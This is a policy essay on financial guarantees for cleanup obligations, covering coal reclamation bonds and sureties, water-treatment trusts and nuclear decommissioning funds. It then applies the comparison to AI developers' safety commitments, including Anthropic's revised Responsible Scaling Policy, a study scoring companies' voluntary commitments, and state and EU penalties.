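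ProPublica found the case still unresolved in 2023. Almost all of Blackjewel's Kentucky mines had been idle for four years, and the companies that had bought most of them had made little progress on the cleanup. Kentucky had tried to forfeit some of the bonds, but the surety went to court, arguing that it had the right to restore the sites itself. As in construction, the surety may be able to finish the work for less than the bond amount, but the land stays unrestored while the two sides argue. For the mines without buyers, the bond's insurer hired Lexington Coal, a firm managed by one of Hoops's sons. Hoops said that Lexington hadn't benefited economically from the contract.

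It was easier to find a new owner for the two Wyoming mines, which Alpha had once self-bonded. Contura, which Alpha's lenders formed, had sold the mines to Blackjewel in 2017 but still held the permits, so it remained liable for reclamation. Contura paid $90 million to end that liability, and a new company called Eagle Specialty Materials took over the mines.

Lexon, which had bonded the Wyoming mines, used their sale to reduce its losses elsewhere by objecting to the deal unless Eagle also took a large number of Blackjewel's eastern mines. Anderson, the Powder River Basin Resource Council's lawyer, told Wyoming News Exchange that Lexon was holding the companies "hostage" because it didn't want to be responsible for 135 unclaimed permits. The pressure had some effect. Cardinal, a company with the same owners as Eagle, was managing 67 of the Kentucky permits and had completed the transfer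 of 57 of them, more than any other buyer. A regulator would struggle to negotiate such a deal. However, Lexon wanted someone else to take over the mines, which would not in itself restore them, and Blackjewel had once been the willing buyer too.

### The gap across Appalachia

In July 2021, Appalachian Voices estimated that the remaining reclamation work across the region would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, while bonds totaled about $3.8 billion. It combined records of land that operators had mined but not fully restored with estimated costs per acre. ProPublica gives the area as 633,000 acres, so the estimate averages roughly $12,000 to $15,500 an acre.

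The group campaigns for stricter regulation of coal, and its estimate depends heavily on the cost it assumes per acre. Taxpayers would have to cover the whole gap only if every operator failed, and many operators will restore their own land. However, comparing totals can hide shortfalls, because a regulator can't spend the surplus from one mine's bond on another mine.

Deign cites a similar estimate from the Reclaiming Appalachia Coalition, that Central Appalachia needs $6 billion of work and has $2.5 billion of bonds. In both estimates, the bonds would cover between 40% and 50% of the cost. The two estimates aren't independent, because Appalachian Voices belongs to the coalition. Both look worse than GAO's finding that about half of forfeited bonds were sufficient, but GAO left out bond pools.

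West Virginia doesn't base its bonds on the full cost of cleanup. According to ProPublica, they are at most $5,000 an acre, less than half of Appalachian Voices' lowest average cost. A 2021 audit for the state legislature found that bonds had covered only a tenth of cleanup costs. The state's Special Reclamation Fund, which comes largely from a tax on coal, has to make up the difference. Associated Press' *West Virginia audit* (2021) reports that the fund was at risk of insolvency and had no known backup plan. Seventy mining companies owed a total of $5.3 million in overdue coal tax, and the auditor recommended not renewing the permits of companies that hadn't paid.

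Fixed amounts also lose value as prices rise. Until 2024, an oil company could cover a lease on federal land with a $10,000 bond, a minimum set in 1960, or all its federal leases nationwide with a $150,000 bond, a minimum set in 1951. Consumer prices rose more than tenfold over that time. The Bureau of Land Management's 2024 rule raised the minimum to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's leases in one state, and abolished nationwide bonds. Most of the increase for a single lease only made up for inflation. The rule phased in the higher amounts for existing bonds, which gave a later administration time to reconsider them. Inflation affects coal's full-cost bonds less because regulators recalculate them every few years.

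### A few sureties behind many mines

A bond can be large enough and still fail because the surety can't pay, as GAO found in Alabama and Alaska. Those losses were small, but they could be much larger if a surety that guarantees many of a state's mines can't pay.

Deign reports that the large insurers' surety businesses have been leaving coal, and that smaller specialists such as Indemnity National have replaced them. When the mining company ERP Compliant Fuels ran out of cash, West Virginia's environmental regulator sued it over its cleanup obligations. It became clear that collecting ERP's bonds would bankrupt Indemnity National, which had also guaranteed nearly 200 of Blackjewel's permits.

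A regulator in that position has little reason to call the bonds. It would collect part of the money for one company's mines and lose the guarantee on every other mine the surety covers. Wyoming had a similar reason not to shut down Alpha, but there the firm that was too important to fail was the mining company, and here it is the surety.

The Treasury's limit on the size of a single bond doesn't prevent this. Suppose a surety has $60 million of capital and surplus, so its limit is $6 million per bond. It guarantees 200 mines for $850,000 each, which is about the average for Indemnity National's Blackjewel bonds. Every bond is well below the limit, but the surety has promised $170 million, nearly three times its capital and surplus. If all 200 mines belong to one company, that company's bankruptcy could ruin the surety. To prevent this, regulators would have to limit the surety's total exposure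 to one company and perhaps to the whole coal industry.

Sureties do try to protect themselves. Hoops told ProPublica that a coal company typically pays its surety between 20% and 50% of a bond's face value. ProPublica calls this a one-time fee, but a payment of that size looks more like collateral than a premium. A surety can also ask the owner for a personal guarantee. *Sen. Justice Must Cover Coal Cos.' $25M Surety Bond Debt* (Patti, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that US Senator Jim Justice must pay a surety more than $25 million. He had personally promised to cover the collateral and overdue premiums that his coal companies owed. An insolvent company has nothing more to lose, and a personal guarantee partly solves this problem by putting the owner's own money at risk. But the surety had to go to court to enforce Justice's guarantee.

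West Virginia's lawmakers have recognised that trouble among coal companies or their sureties could strain the reclamation fund, but they also found that larger bonds would cause "undue financial hardships" (West Virginia Legislature, *West Virginia Code §33-61*). They decided to create a mutual insurance company for the mining industry, with $50 million in starting capital transferred from funds at the Department of Environmental Protection (*West Virginia Code §33-61-8*). A new insurer would make the state less dependent on a few private sureties. But much of the risk would remain with the state, because the capital comes from the department that already has to find the money when bonds fall short.

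### Water treatment without an end date

Coal mining can expose minerals and heavy metals to air and water, which react to form acidic, polluted water called acid mine drainage. A mine can produce it long after mining stops. Regulators can't approve a coal mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the initial bond doesn't include the cost of treating it. If the pollution appears anyway, the regulator has to ask the operator for a larger bond.

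Surety bonds are poorly suited to long-term water treatment. The Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state regulators, told GAO that surety bonds are meant for shorter, well-defined obligations that are very likely to end in the bond's release. A surety can estimate what it costs to regrade and replant 300 acres and roughly when the job will end. Water treatment may never end, so the surety can't be sure its bond will ever be released. Some AI safety commitments have the same problem. A developer that promises to protect a dangerous model from theft must do so for as long as the model remains dangerous.

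Suppose treating a mine's water costs $500,000 a year. A $5 million bond would pay for ten years of treatment, or about twelve if the state invested the money at 3% above inflation. To pay for treatment indefinitely, the fund would have to earn $500,000 a year after inflation. At a 3% return, that requires $500,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $16.7 million. At 2%, it requires $25 million. A small mistake about future returns can therefore leave a permanent obligation badly underfunded, even if engineers have estimated the cost of treatment correctly.

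The operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left acidic, metal-laden water draining towards the Alamosa River. The state held a bond of less than $10 million, but government agencies have since spent more than $150 million on the site, and the water still needs treatment.

A trust fund suits this kind of obligation better, because an outside trustee can invest the money and spend the income on treatment every year. OSMRE allows such trusts in Tennessee partly for this reason. Pennsylvania lets operators set up trusts that foundations maintain and the state monitors. West Virginia treats water at forfeited mines mainly with money from a tax on each ton of coal, so this funding shrinks when coal production falls.

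Pennsylvania's trusts have done fairly well. The state's environmental regulator classes 69 trusts as fully funded, and in July 2026 they held $356.9 million against a target of $276.6 million (Pennsylvania DEP, 2026). They need some of that surplus as a margin because investment values and costs can change. Between April and July, with the number of trusts unchanged, their total value fell by about $10 million and their target rose by $2 million. In 2015, the 44 trusts that the state then called fully funded held only 88% of their target.

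Another seven trusts are only partly funded, with $56.9 million of the $125 million they need. If the companies behind them fail before paying in the rest, the state will have less than half of the money it needs to treat their water. The surplus in the other trusts doesn't solve this, since one company's trust isn't meant to pay for treating another company's water. Pennsylvania also still holds 52 bonds for water treatment, worth $189 million, down from 75 bonds in 2015.

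## Nuclear decommissioning funds: money set aside while the plant earns

Cleaning up a closed nuclear power station is also expensive, but the owner normally starts saving for it while the station is still selling electricity. Before owners can run a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires them to show how they will pay to dismantle it. NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) puts the trust funds for the country's 94 operating reactors at about $84 billion at the end of 2024. That is roughly eight times the value of the coal reclamation bonds GAO counted in 2017.

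### What the money is for

Decommissioning begins once the owner has permanently shut down a reactor and removed its fuel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) describes two ways to decommission a plant. The owner can dismantle it immediately, which generally takes five years or more, and ship the contaminated equipment to a disposal site for radioactive waste. Or the owner can maintain and monitor the closed plant for decades while the radioactivity decays, and then dismantle it. Either way, the owner normally has to finish within 60 years of the shutdown. Waiting also gives the trust fund longer to grow, so an owner short of money has a reason to wait.

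The NRC defines decommissioning narrowly, as reducing radioactivity enough to end the licence and release the site. The definition excludes managing the spent fuel, which stays with the owner until the Department of Energy takes it, and cleaning up non-radioactive pollution such as acids and heavy metals. GAO reported that owners had to pay for both from separate funds. A trust that meets the NRC's funding requirement may therefore cover only part of the site's costs.

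### How owners can provide it

NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, the main federal rule, gives owners several options for covering decommissioning costs. An owner can prepay by putting enough money into a trust or similar account before the plant starts operating, or it can build up an external sinking fund, an account it pays into over the plant's life. Both kinds of account must be separate from the owner's assets and outside its administrative control. According to GAO, the most common arrangement is a trust fund that grows over the life of the reactor.

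An owner can instead provide a surety bond, a letter of credit, insurance or a company guarantee. It can also use contracts that require its electricity customers to pay for decommissioning even when the plant isn't running. A federal agency that owns a reactor only has to estimate the cost and state that it will obtain the money when needed.

The rule is also meant to keep a trust from losing value at the same time as the plant's owner. At plants that don't belong to regulated electric utilities, the owner can't manage the trust's day-to-day investments, and the trustee can't buy securities of the owner or any other reactor operator, except through index funds. Before decommissioning starts, the trustee must usually give the NRC 30 working days' notice of any payment other than routine expenses, and can't make the payment if the NRC objects.

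The rules for nuclear surety bonds are meant to prevent the kind of gap between guarantees that Wyoming allowed at Alpha's mines. A surety that doesn't want to renew a bond must give at least 90 days' notice. If the owner can't provide an acceptable replacement within 30 days of the notice, the surety must pay the bond's full value into the decommissioning trust before the bond expires, and nobody has to prove that the owner has defaulted. The surety therefore can't drop its obligation just because the owner is getting into trouble.

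Company guarantees don't have this protection, but the NRC's financial tests for them are stricter than those for coal self-bonds. Broadly, a parent company needs a tangible net worth of at least six times the amount it guarantees. A company that guarantees its own obligation needs at least ten times the amount, and if it issues bonds to borrow money, those bonds must be rated A or better. The coal rules require a net worth of only four times the amount. The NRC also forbids an owner to guarantee itself if a parent company controls most of its voting shares. With these larger multiples, the NRC should get more warning than coal regulators had.

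Electricity customers often pay for the trusts. An owner can rely entirely on a sinking fund only if it recovers the cost through regulated electricity prices or through a "non-bypassable charge", which customers can't avoid by changing supplier. Other owners can also use a sinking fund, but they must add a guarantee to cover whatever they haven't saved yet.

This makes saving much easier for a regulated utility than for a coal company. A utility with a million customers that needs $500 million in 40 years could collect it by charging each customer $12.50 a year, or less if the fund earns a return. A coal operator that raised its prices to build a similar fund could lose its customers to a competitor. An AI developer would face much the same risk unless its competitors had to make similar payments.

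### The minimum amount

The rule calculates a minimum for each reactor from its type and its thermal power, P, which is its heat output in megawatts. In millions of January 1986 dollars, the minimum is:

- 75 + 0.0088P for a pressurised-water reactor;
- 104 + 0.009P for a boiling-water reactor.

These formulas apply to reactors between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts. A smaller reactor uses the figure for 1,200 megawatts, and a larger one has a fixed minimum of $105 million, or $135 million if it is a boiling-water reactor. Boiling-water reactors have more contaminated equipment to remove because steam from the reactor goes straight through the turbine.

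For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, the formulas give 75 + 26.4 = $101.4 million and 104 + 27 = $131 million. The owner then multiplies the result by an adjustment factor of at least 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B are the costs of labour, energy and waste burial as multiples of their January 1986 levels.

Labour and energy costs come from federal statistics, and the labour figure varies by region. The burial figures are in *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (Short and Toyooka, 2025), which the NRC updates periodically. In 2023, 71 of the 93 operating reactors used the figures for states without access to a disposal site of their own. Short and Toyooka's draft gives 2024 values of 12.405 for pressurised-water reactors and 11.658 for boiling-water reactors. The table uses these values and assumes that labour and energy each cost three times as much as in 1986, which is close to the rise in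 consumer prices.

| 3,000-megawatt reactor | Pressurised-water | Boiling-water |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in 1986 dollars | $101.4 million | $131 million |
| Labour and energy: 0.78 × 3 (assumed) | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Waste burial: 0.22 × B | 2.73 | 2.56 |
| Adjustment factor | 5.07 | 4.90 |
| Approximate minimum in 2024 dollars | $514 million | $643 million |

The result depends only moderately on the assumed cost of labour. If labour cost 3.5 times as much as in 1986, the minimum for the pressurised-water reactor would rise to about $547 million.

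Waste burial was 22% of the cost in 1986 but is more than half of the adjusted minimum. The total therefore depends heavily on where the owner can send its waste. With the same labour and energy assumptions, a pressurised-water reactor in the states that share the Texas disposal site would need about $386 million if it used only that site, while one that had to use only the South Carolina site would need about $1.1 billion. But owners with access to the South Carolina site can send most of their waste to Utah instead, which lowers the figure to about $523 million.

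The minimum can also fall without any change at the reactor. Between 2022 and 2024 the Utah site cut its prices, and burial costs for pressurised-water reactors in the largest group fell by 9.5%. For the reactor in the table, that alone would have reduced the minimum by about $29 million. If prices rise again after the plant closes, the owner will no longer have income from its electricity to help make up the difference.

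### How the minimum compares with detailed estimates

The formula is based on studies from 1978 and 1980. NRC (1997) acknowledged that the minimums might not represent current technology or conditions at particular sites, but the formula stayed the same.

In 2012 GAO compared the formula's results with owners' more detailed estimates for 12 reactors that had both for the same year. The formula gave between 57% and 76% of the detailed estimate for five reactors, and between 84% and 103% for the other seven. At the reactor with the largest gap, the formula gave $474 million and the owner's estimate was $836 million.

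Across the 12 reactors, the formula amounts add up to about 81% of the detailed estimates, although the figures are in dollars of different years. The sample wasn't random, so the gap at other reactors could be larger or smaller. Perhaps more worrying, eight of the detailed estimates were made less than seven years before the reactor's original licence was due to expire, which would have left little time to save the difference. Nine of the 12 reactors had since received licence extensions.

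The NRC had said the formula was meant to provide the "bulk" of the money, and GAO asked it to say how much that was. The NRC initially replied that its overall system was comprehensive enough that it did not need to define the term. In 2014 it told GAO that "bulk" meant the low end of the range of costs. It also had a national laboratory re-examine the formula, then decided not to change it. One reason was that owners must supply a detailed estimate about five years before a planned closure, or within two years after an early one. This is reasonable for plants that close on schedule, but after an early closure the owner may not produce the detailed estimate until the plant has stopped earning money.

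The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Decommissioning Funds Program* (2016) recommended that the agency examine whether to update the formula or require detailed estimates instead. An industry representative told the auditors that about 95% of owners had a detailed estimate, though they didn't necessarily send it to the NRC. According to Short and Toyooka, owners reported figures based on such an estimate for only four of 93 reactors in 2023. The NRC was therefore mostly checking the trusts against a number that owners didn't use for their own planning.

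One owner told the auditors that the formula gave $600 million for its site, but its own estimate was $2.2 billion. NRC staff objected that the first figure covered one reactor, while the second covered several reactors and extra state requirements for waste. The auditors said the staff gave them no evidence for this. Even if the staff were right and the site had two reactors, the formula would give $1.2 billion, a little over half of the owner's estimate.

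The NRC's general estimates are lower still. *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025), which the NRC's inspector general commissioned, quotes an NRC estimate from October 2022 that decommissioning generally costs $300 million to $400 million per reactor. The NRC had given the same range in 2015. Of the 12 detailed estimates from 2002 to 2010 that GAO collected, 11 were above that range.

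The NRC treats reactors licensed under its newer rules, Part 53, somewhat differently. eCFR's *Annual adjustments to cost estimates for decommissioning* requires their owners to update a cost estimate every year and lets them use an adjustment factor approved for their site.

### The market fall and the shortfalls

Investing the money in the trusts reduces how much customers have to pay, but the trusts can lose value when markets fall. In its 2009 review, the NRC found that the decommissioning funds for 27 of the 104 operating reactors were short by more than $2.4 billion in total, an average of about $89 million each. GAO attributed this partly to the fall in financial markets that began in 2007.

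NRC guidance gave owners two or five years to correct a shortfall, depending on the type of owner. They could pay in more money, get a guarantee from a parent company, or wait for the investments to grow. The NRC began enforcement proceedings in three cases where owners' reports were deficient. Officials told GAO that the proceedings worked partly because they were public.

By the end of 2014, only one owner was reporting shortfalls, at three plants. NRC staff calculated that these ranged from about $6 million to $84 million. The owner closed the shortfalls, possibly without paying in more money, because the NRC extended the plants' licences by 20 years, which gave the trusts longer to grow.

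The NRC usually lets owners assume that a trust will earn up to 2% a year above inflation. At that rate, $346 million grows to about $514 million in 20 years. An owner with $346 million and a new 20-year extension could therefore meet the minimum for the pressurised-water reactor in the table without adding money. If the plant closed the following year, the trust would be about $168 million short of the cost of dismantling it immediately.

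Rising markets probably account for much of the trusts' recovery. The funds for operating reactors held about $53 billion at the end of 2014, $67 billion in December 2022 and $84 billion two years later. Owners and their customers also paid in, but new contributions alone are unlikely to explain the 25% increase from 2022 to 2024.

In its February 2026 review, the NRC found no shortfalls at any of the 94 operating reactors. Another 23 reactors were already in decommissioning, with about $11.5 billion in their trusts, and all had either enough money or additional guarantees. This is a much better record than coal's, since only about half of forfeited coal bonds were known to be large enough. But the NRC mostly compared the operating reactors' trusts with the formula, after several good years for investors. It also counts the trusts' expected growth, so a trust can hold less than the minimum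 without the NRC calling it a shortfall.

### Vermont Yankee's early closure

The Vermont Yankee plant closed before its trust had grown large enough to cover decommissioning. Its licence ran until 2032, but its owner, Entergy, shut it down at the end of 2014 because it was struggling to compete with electricity from cheap natural gas. Entergy estimated the total cost of decommissioning at about $1.24 billion, and the trust held roughly $660 million.

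The estimate included the cost of managing spent fuel and restoring the site, so not all of the gap counted as a shortfall under the NRC's rules, though somebody still had to pay for that work. At 2% above inflation, $660 million would take about 32 years to reach $1.24 billion, even if Entergy withdrew nothing. Entergy planned to leave the plant in safe storage for decades while the trust grew.

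This made the closure affordable on paper, but it left Vermont with an idle nuclear plant and the risk that costs would grow faster than the trust. It also required a responsible owner to exist for several more decades. A coal regulator could rarely wait like this, because an unrestored mine can deteriorate quickly and its bond doesn't normally grow.

In January 2019 Entergy sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition and decommissioning company. NorthStar took over the trust along with the obligation, and promised to dismantle the plant by 2030. The sale brought the work forward by decades. It also made the result depend on whether NorthStar could do the job with the money available, so Vermont obtained additional financial guarantees before approving the deal.

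The Zion plant in Illinois shows why such guarantees are useful. Its trust ran out of money in 2018, before the decommissioning company, ZionSolutions, had finished the work. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Oversight of the Adequacy of Decommissioning Trust Funds* (2021), the company's parent, EnergySolutions, provided more money from its own cash reserves and a letter of credit to back up the trust. The auditors didn't examine why the trust had run out. The backup worked because the parent could afford to pay, and a regulator can't assume that about a failing firm.

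### The dispute over spent fuel

Owners of closed plants have often asked to use their trusts for spent fuel, which the NRC's minimum doesn't cover. They need an exemption to spend money meant for radiological decommissioning this way. The 2016 audit found that five recently closed sites had all asked the NRC for permission to spend money on work outside its definition of decommissioning, and that the NRC had agreed each time.

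In 2015, the NRC gave Entergy an exemption that let it spend money from Vermont Yankee's decommissioning trust on managing spent fuel. Vermont and two utilities objected to the planned withdrawals because money spent on fuel would no longer be available to clean up the site. Customers had also paid into the trust while the plant was operating, expecting the money to be used for decommissioning.

The owners also have a reasonable argument. The fuel has to be kept safe, and the Department of Energy, which was supposed to begin removing it in 1998, has not taken it. If a trust holds more than the radiological work will cost, it makes little sense to leave the surplus untouched while the owner struggles to pay for guards and storage. Some trusts also include money that states required owners to collect for fuel or site restoration. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that owners may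 not need an exemption to spend that money if they account for it separately, so at least one of the five exemptions appeared unnecessary.

Spending a trust's surplus is risky because the surplus depends on a forecast. If a trust holds $700 million and dismantling the plant should cost $600 million, the owner appears to have $100 million to spare. Suppose the NRC grants an exemption that lets the owner spend that $100 million on managing spent fuel, and dismantling then costs 10% more than expected. The trust will be $60 million short, although it would have had enough without the exemption. The risk is greater at plants like Vermont Yankee, where the forecast included decades of investment growth as well as the cost of the work.

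The NRC could have reduced the disagreement by setting clearer rules. In 2016 the auditors found no single document listing which expenses counted as "legitimate decommissioning activities", although NRC staff said that various documents gave examples. Owners were also still counting money meant for other purposes in their decommissioning balances. In 2021 the auditors found 23 cases where the NRC's worksheets listed the same balance for decommissioning and spent fuel, with no evidence that the NRC had allowed the owner to combine the money. Counting the same money for both purposes could easily lead the NRC to conclude wrongly that each had enough.

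### Checking balances and spending

The 2021 audit found errors or missing information in 48 of the 55 sets of worksheets and reports it examined, all for plants in decommissioning. The most common problem was a missing reviewer sign-off, which occurred 36 times. The NRC's independent calculation of the funding was missing in 25 cases. These mistakes don't mean that money was missing, but an incomplete independent review offers little protection.

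The NRC also wasn't checking whether trustees followed its investment rules. It had told GAO in 2015 that federal banking regulators already covered these rules when they examined the trustees, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found no agreements for other agencies to enforce them. A trust could therefore hold too many shares in nuclear companies without the NRC knowing.

Inspectors have found little misuse of the trusts. In 2023 and 2024 they discovered that the owners of four plants (Palisades, Pilgrim, Oyster Creek and Indian Point) had spent a total of $266,000 from the trusts on unrelated activities, about 0.002% of the money held for reactors in decommissioning. The owners were all companies belonging to Holtec, another decommissioning specialist.

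These violations led the inspector general to hire the accounting firm Crowe to assess the NRC's oversight. Crowe completed its work in August 2025, and the inspector general published it that November, according to Radwaste Solutions' *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025). Crowe concluded that the oversight was adequate but found several reasons the NRC might miss other misuse. The inspectors who found the four cases had no financial training. The NRC rarely spot-checked bank statements, and its reviews of trusts at operating plants didn't examine in detail how owners had spent withdrawals. Two licences required owners to notify the NRC before withdrawing money, but staff knew about only one of these requirements.

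Crowe also compared estimated and actual spending in 62 annual reports for 2020 to 2024. Actual spending was higher than estimated in 49 of them, or 79%. Owners gave a reasonable explanation in 38 of those 49, such as doing some of the work earlier than planned, and no explanation in the other 11. In seven of those 11, spending was at least 25% above the estimate, the level at which the NRC usually investigates. Higher spending in one year doesn't necessarily mean a higher total cost, but the NRC needs to know whether the total has risen before the money runs out.

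Restarting a closed plant creates a newer problem, because any trust money spent on the restart will not be available when the plant closes again. Owners are trying to restart three closed plants, partly because data centres and AI are increasing the demand for electricity. At one of them, Palisades in Michigan, Holtec kept withdrawing money from the trust after deciding to seek a restart. It told the NRC that it was reimbursing itself for earlier decommissioning work, and supplied details of the expenses. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found no rule requiring owners to give such details once a plant has moved from decommissioning to restarting.

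### When the owner goes bankrupt

The most direct comparison with coal comes from two nuclear plant owners that filed for bankruptcy. PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed in 2001 and again in 2019. FirstEnergy Solutions, whose group owned three nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed in 2018. Both companies reorganised, and the plants kept operating.

Creditors don't appear to have taken the decommissioning money in any of these cases. In 2016, long after PG&E's first bankruptcy, NRC staff told auditors that no reactor owner had ever failed to meet its decommissioning obligation for lack of funds. The NRC's latest review found that every operating reactor involved in the later bankruptcies had adequate funding at the end of 2024. This evidence is indirect, since an owner could have replaced money that a trust had lost. But it fits the legal rules, which keep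 the trust separate from the owner's assets and let it pay only for decommissioning and its own expenses until the work is finished.

Suppose an owner goes bankrupt with $3 billion of assets and $5 billion of ordinary debts, and its reactor will cost $600 million to dismantle. If the owner had only promised to pay for the work, and a court treated that promise like its other debts, every creditor would receive about 54 cents on the dollar, leaving about $321 million for decommissioning. If the owner had already put $600 million into a trust, the work would be fully funded, and the other creditors would share the remaining $2.4 billion and receive 48 cents on the dollar. The trust shifts the loss to lenders, who can find out about the trust before they lend and charge more for the risk.

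The coal companies' self-bonds set no money aside, so Wyoming had to bargain with Alpha, Arch and Peabody for claims worth about 16% of what the companies had promised. A regulator with a fully funded trust doesn't need to bargain for the cleanup money or keep a weak company in business to earn it, so it can concentrate on whether the owner is still running the plant safely.

The nuclear bankruptcies could have been harder tests, however, because PG&E and FirstEnergy Solutions still had plants that could sell electricity, and PG&E also had customers whose regulated bills could help it recover. None of the cases shows what would happen if an owner liquidated soon after an early closure, with the trust half full and only a company guarantee to cover the rest. The trust would protect the money already in it, but the regulator would have to try to collect the remainder from the bankrupt owner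 or its parent.

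## Proposals and rules that put AI developers' money at stake

A nuclear plant's trust fund holds money for dismantling the plant even if the owner no longer wants to do the work. AI developers have set aside no comparable money to back their safety frameworks. A developer writes its own promises, usually judges whether it has kept them, and can change them. Some governments now fine developers for certain failures, and several writers have proposed ways to put more money at stake.

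### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology and controls against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It recommends stronger measures to the whole industry, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing the weights, but no longer promises to take them itself.

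Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A surety that guaranteed a promise tied to such a threshold would have the same difficulty, because nobody could say with confidence whether the promise was due.

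The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A bond could strengthen that incentive if the developer decides when its own promise applies, because declaring that a threshold had been reached would put the bond at risk.

The pledge had never been as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that originally let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, the company could also loosen them if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Semafor's *Anthropic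 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think honesty was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Still, they note that breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Those were most of the consequences Anthropic faced for breaking it, and the revision removed much of that risk at no direct cost.

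In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. One goal was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal on October 6, 2026. The goal would suit a bond quite well because it had a deadline and a measurable result, but Anthropic measured the result itself, and a bond would need someone else to do that.

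A bond would also have to deal with revisions to the policy, which had gone through eight versions by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated a stricter security standard, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic considered both changes minor, and the second may have led to better tests. But a builder can't change the plans for a school without the owner's agreement, and a safety bond would similarly need someone with the right to refuse changes to the policy.

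Developers sometimes slow down even when no penalty requires it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. This suggests that promises without money behind them have some value, but other people can't rely on a pause that the company is free to call off.

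### How 16 companies scored on eight promises

Evidence on whether developers keep their promises is thin. The best attempt to collect it is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The paper divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it, and looks for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

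The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

These scores can differ from the share of promises kept. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep a promise privately and get no credit. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average on that commitment to 92%.

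The lowest average score was for protecting model weights, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list as scoring zero but give 100% in their detailed results. This discrepancy hardly affects their conclusion that public evidence of security is poor, but it would matter a great deal to Palantir if a bond depended on the score.

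Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team then discussed the other 117. Some disagreement was inevitable with promises as vague as "protecting children", but if informed people who share a rubric initially disagree about a quarter of the answers, a surety could find grounds to dispute many claims. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. Any bond would need to specify this too.

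### What governments can already take

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

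California's law already does part of what an AI safety bond would do, since a developer can lose money for breaking a promise even if no one has been hurt. The sums are small, though. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to an October 2026 article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. That averages about $142 million a day, or $1 million roughly every ten minutes.

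About 80% of that commitment is reportedly non-cancellable, so Anthropic would have to pay for most of the computers even if it paused. If keeping a safety promise left a quarter of the non-cancellable capacity idle for six weeks, the idle computers would cost about $1.2 billion, before counting lost sales. A $1 million fine adds almost nothing to the case for pausing, although it might damage the company's reputation.

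Fines under the European Union's AI Act are closer to the right size. They can reach €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. But the fines apply only to breaches of the Act's requirements, and a developer's voluntary promises can go further than those.

Fines can also discourage ambitious promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that this document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. A company has good reason to keep its legal duties separate from its aspirations, but the fines then apply to the less ambitious document. If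 developers could choose which promises a bond covered, they might likewise choose the less ambitious ones.

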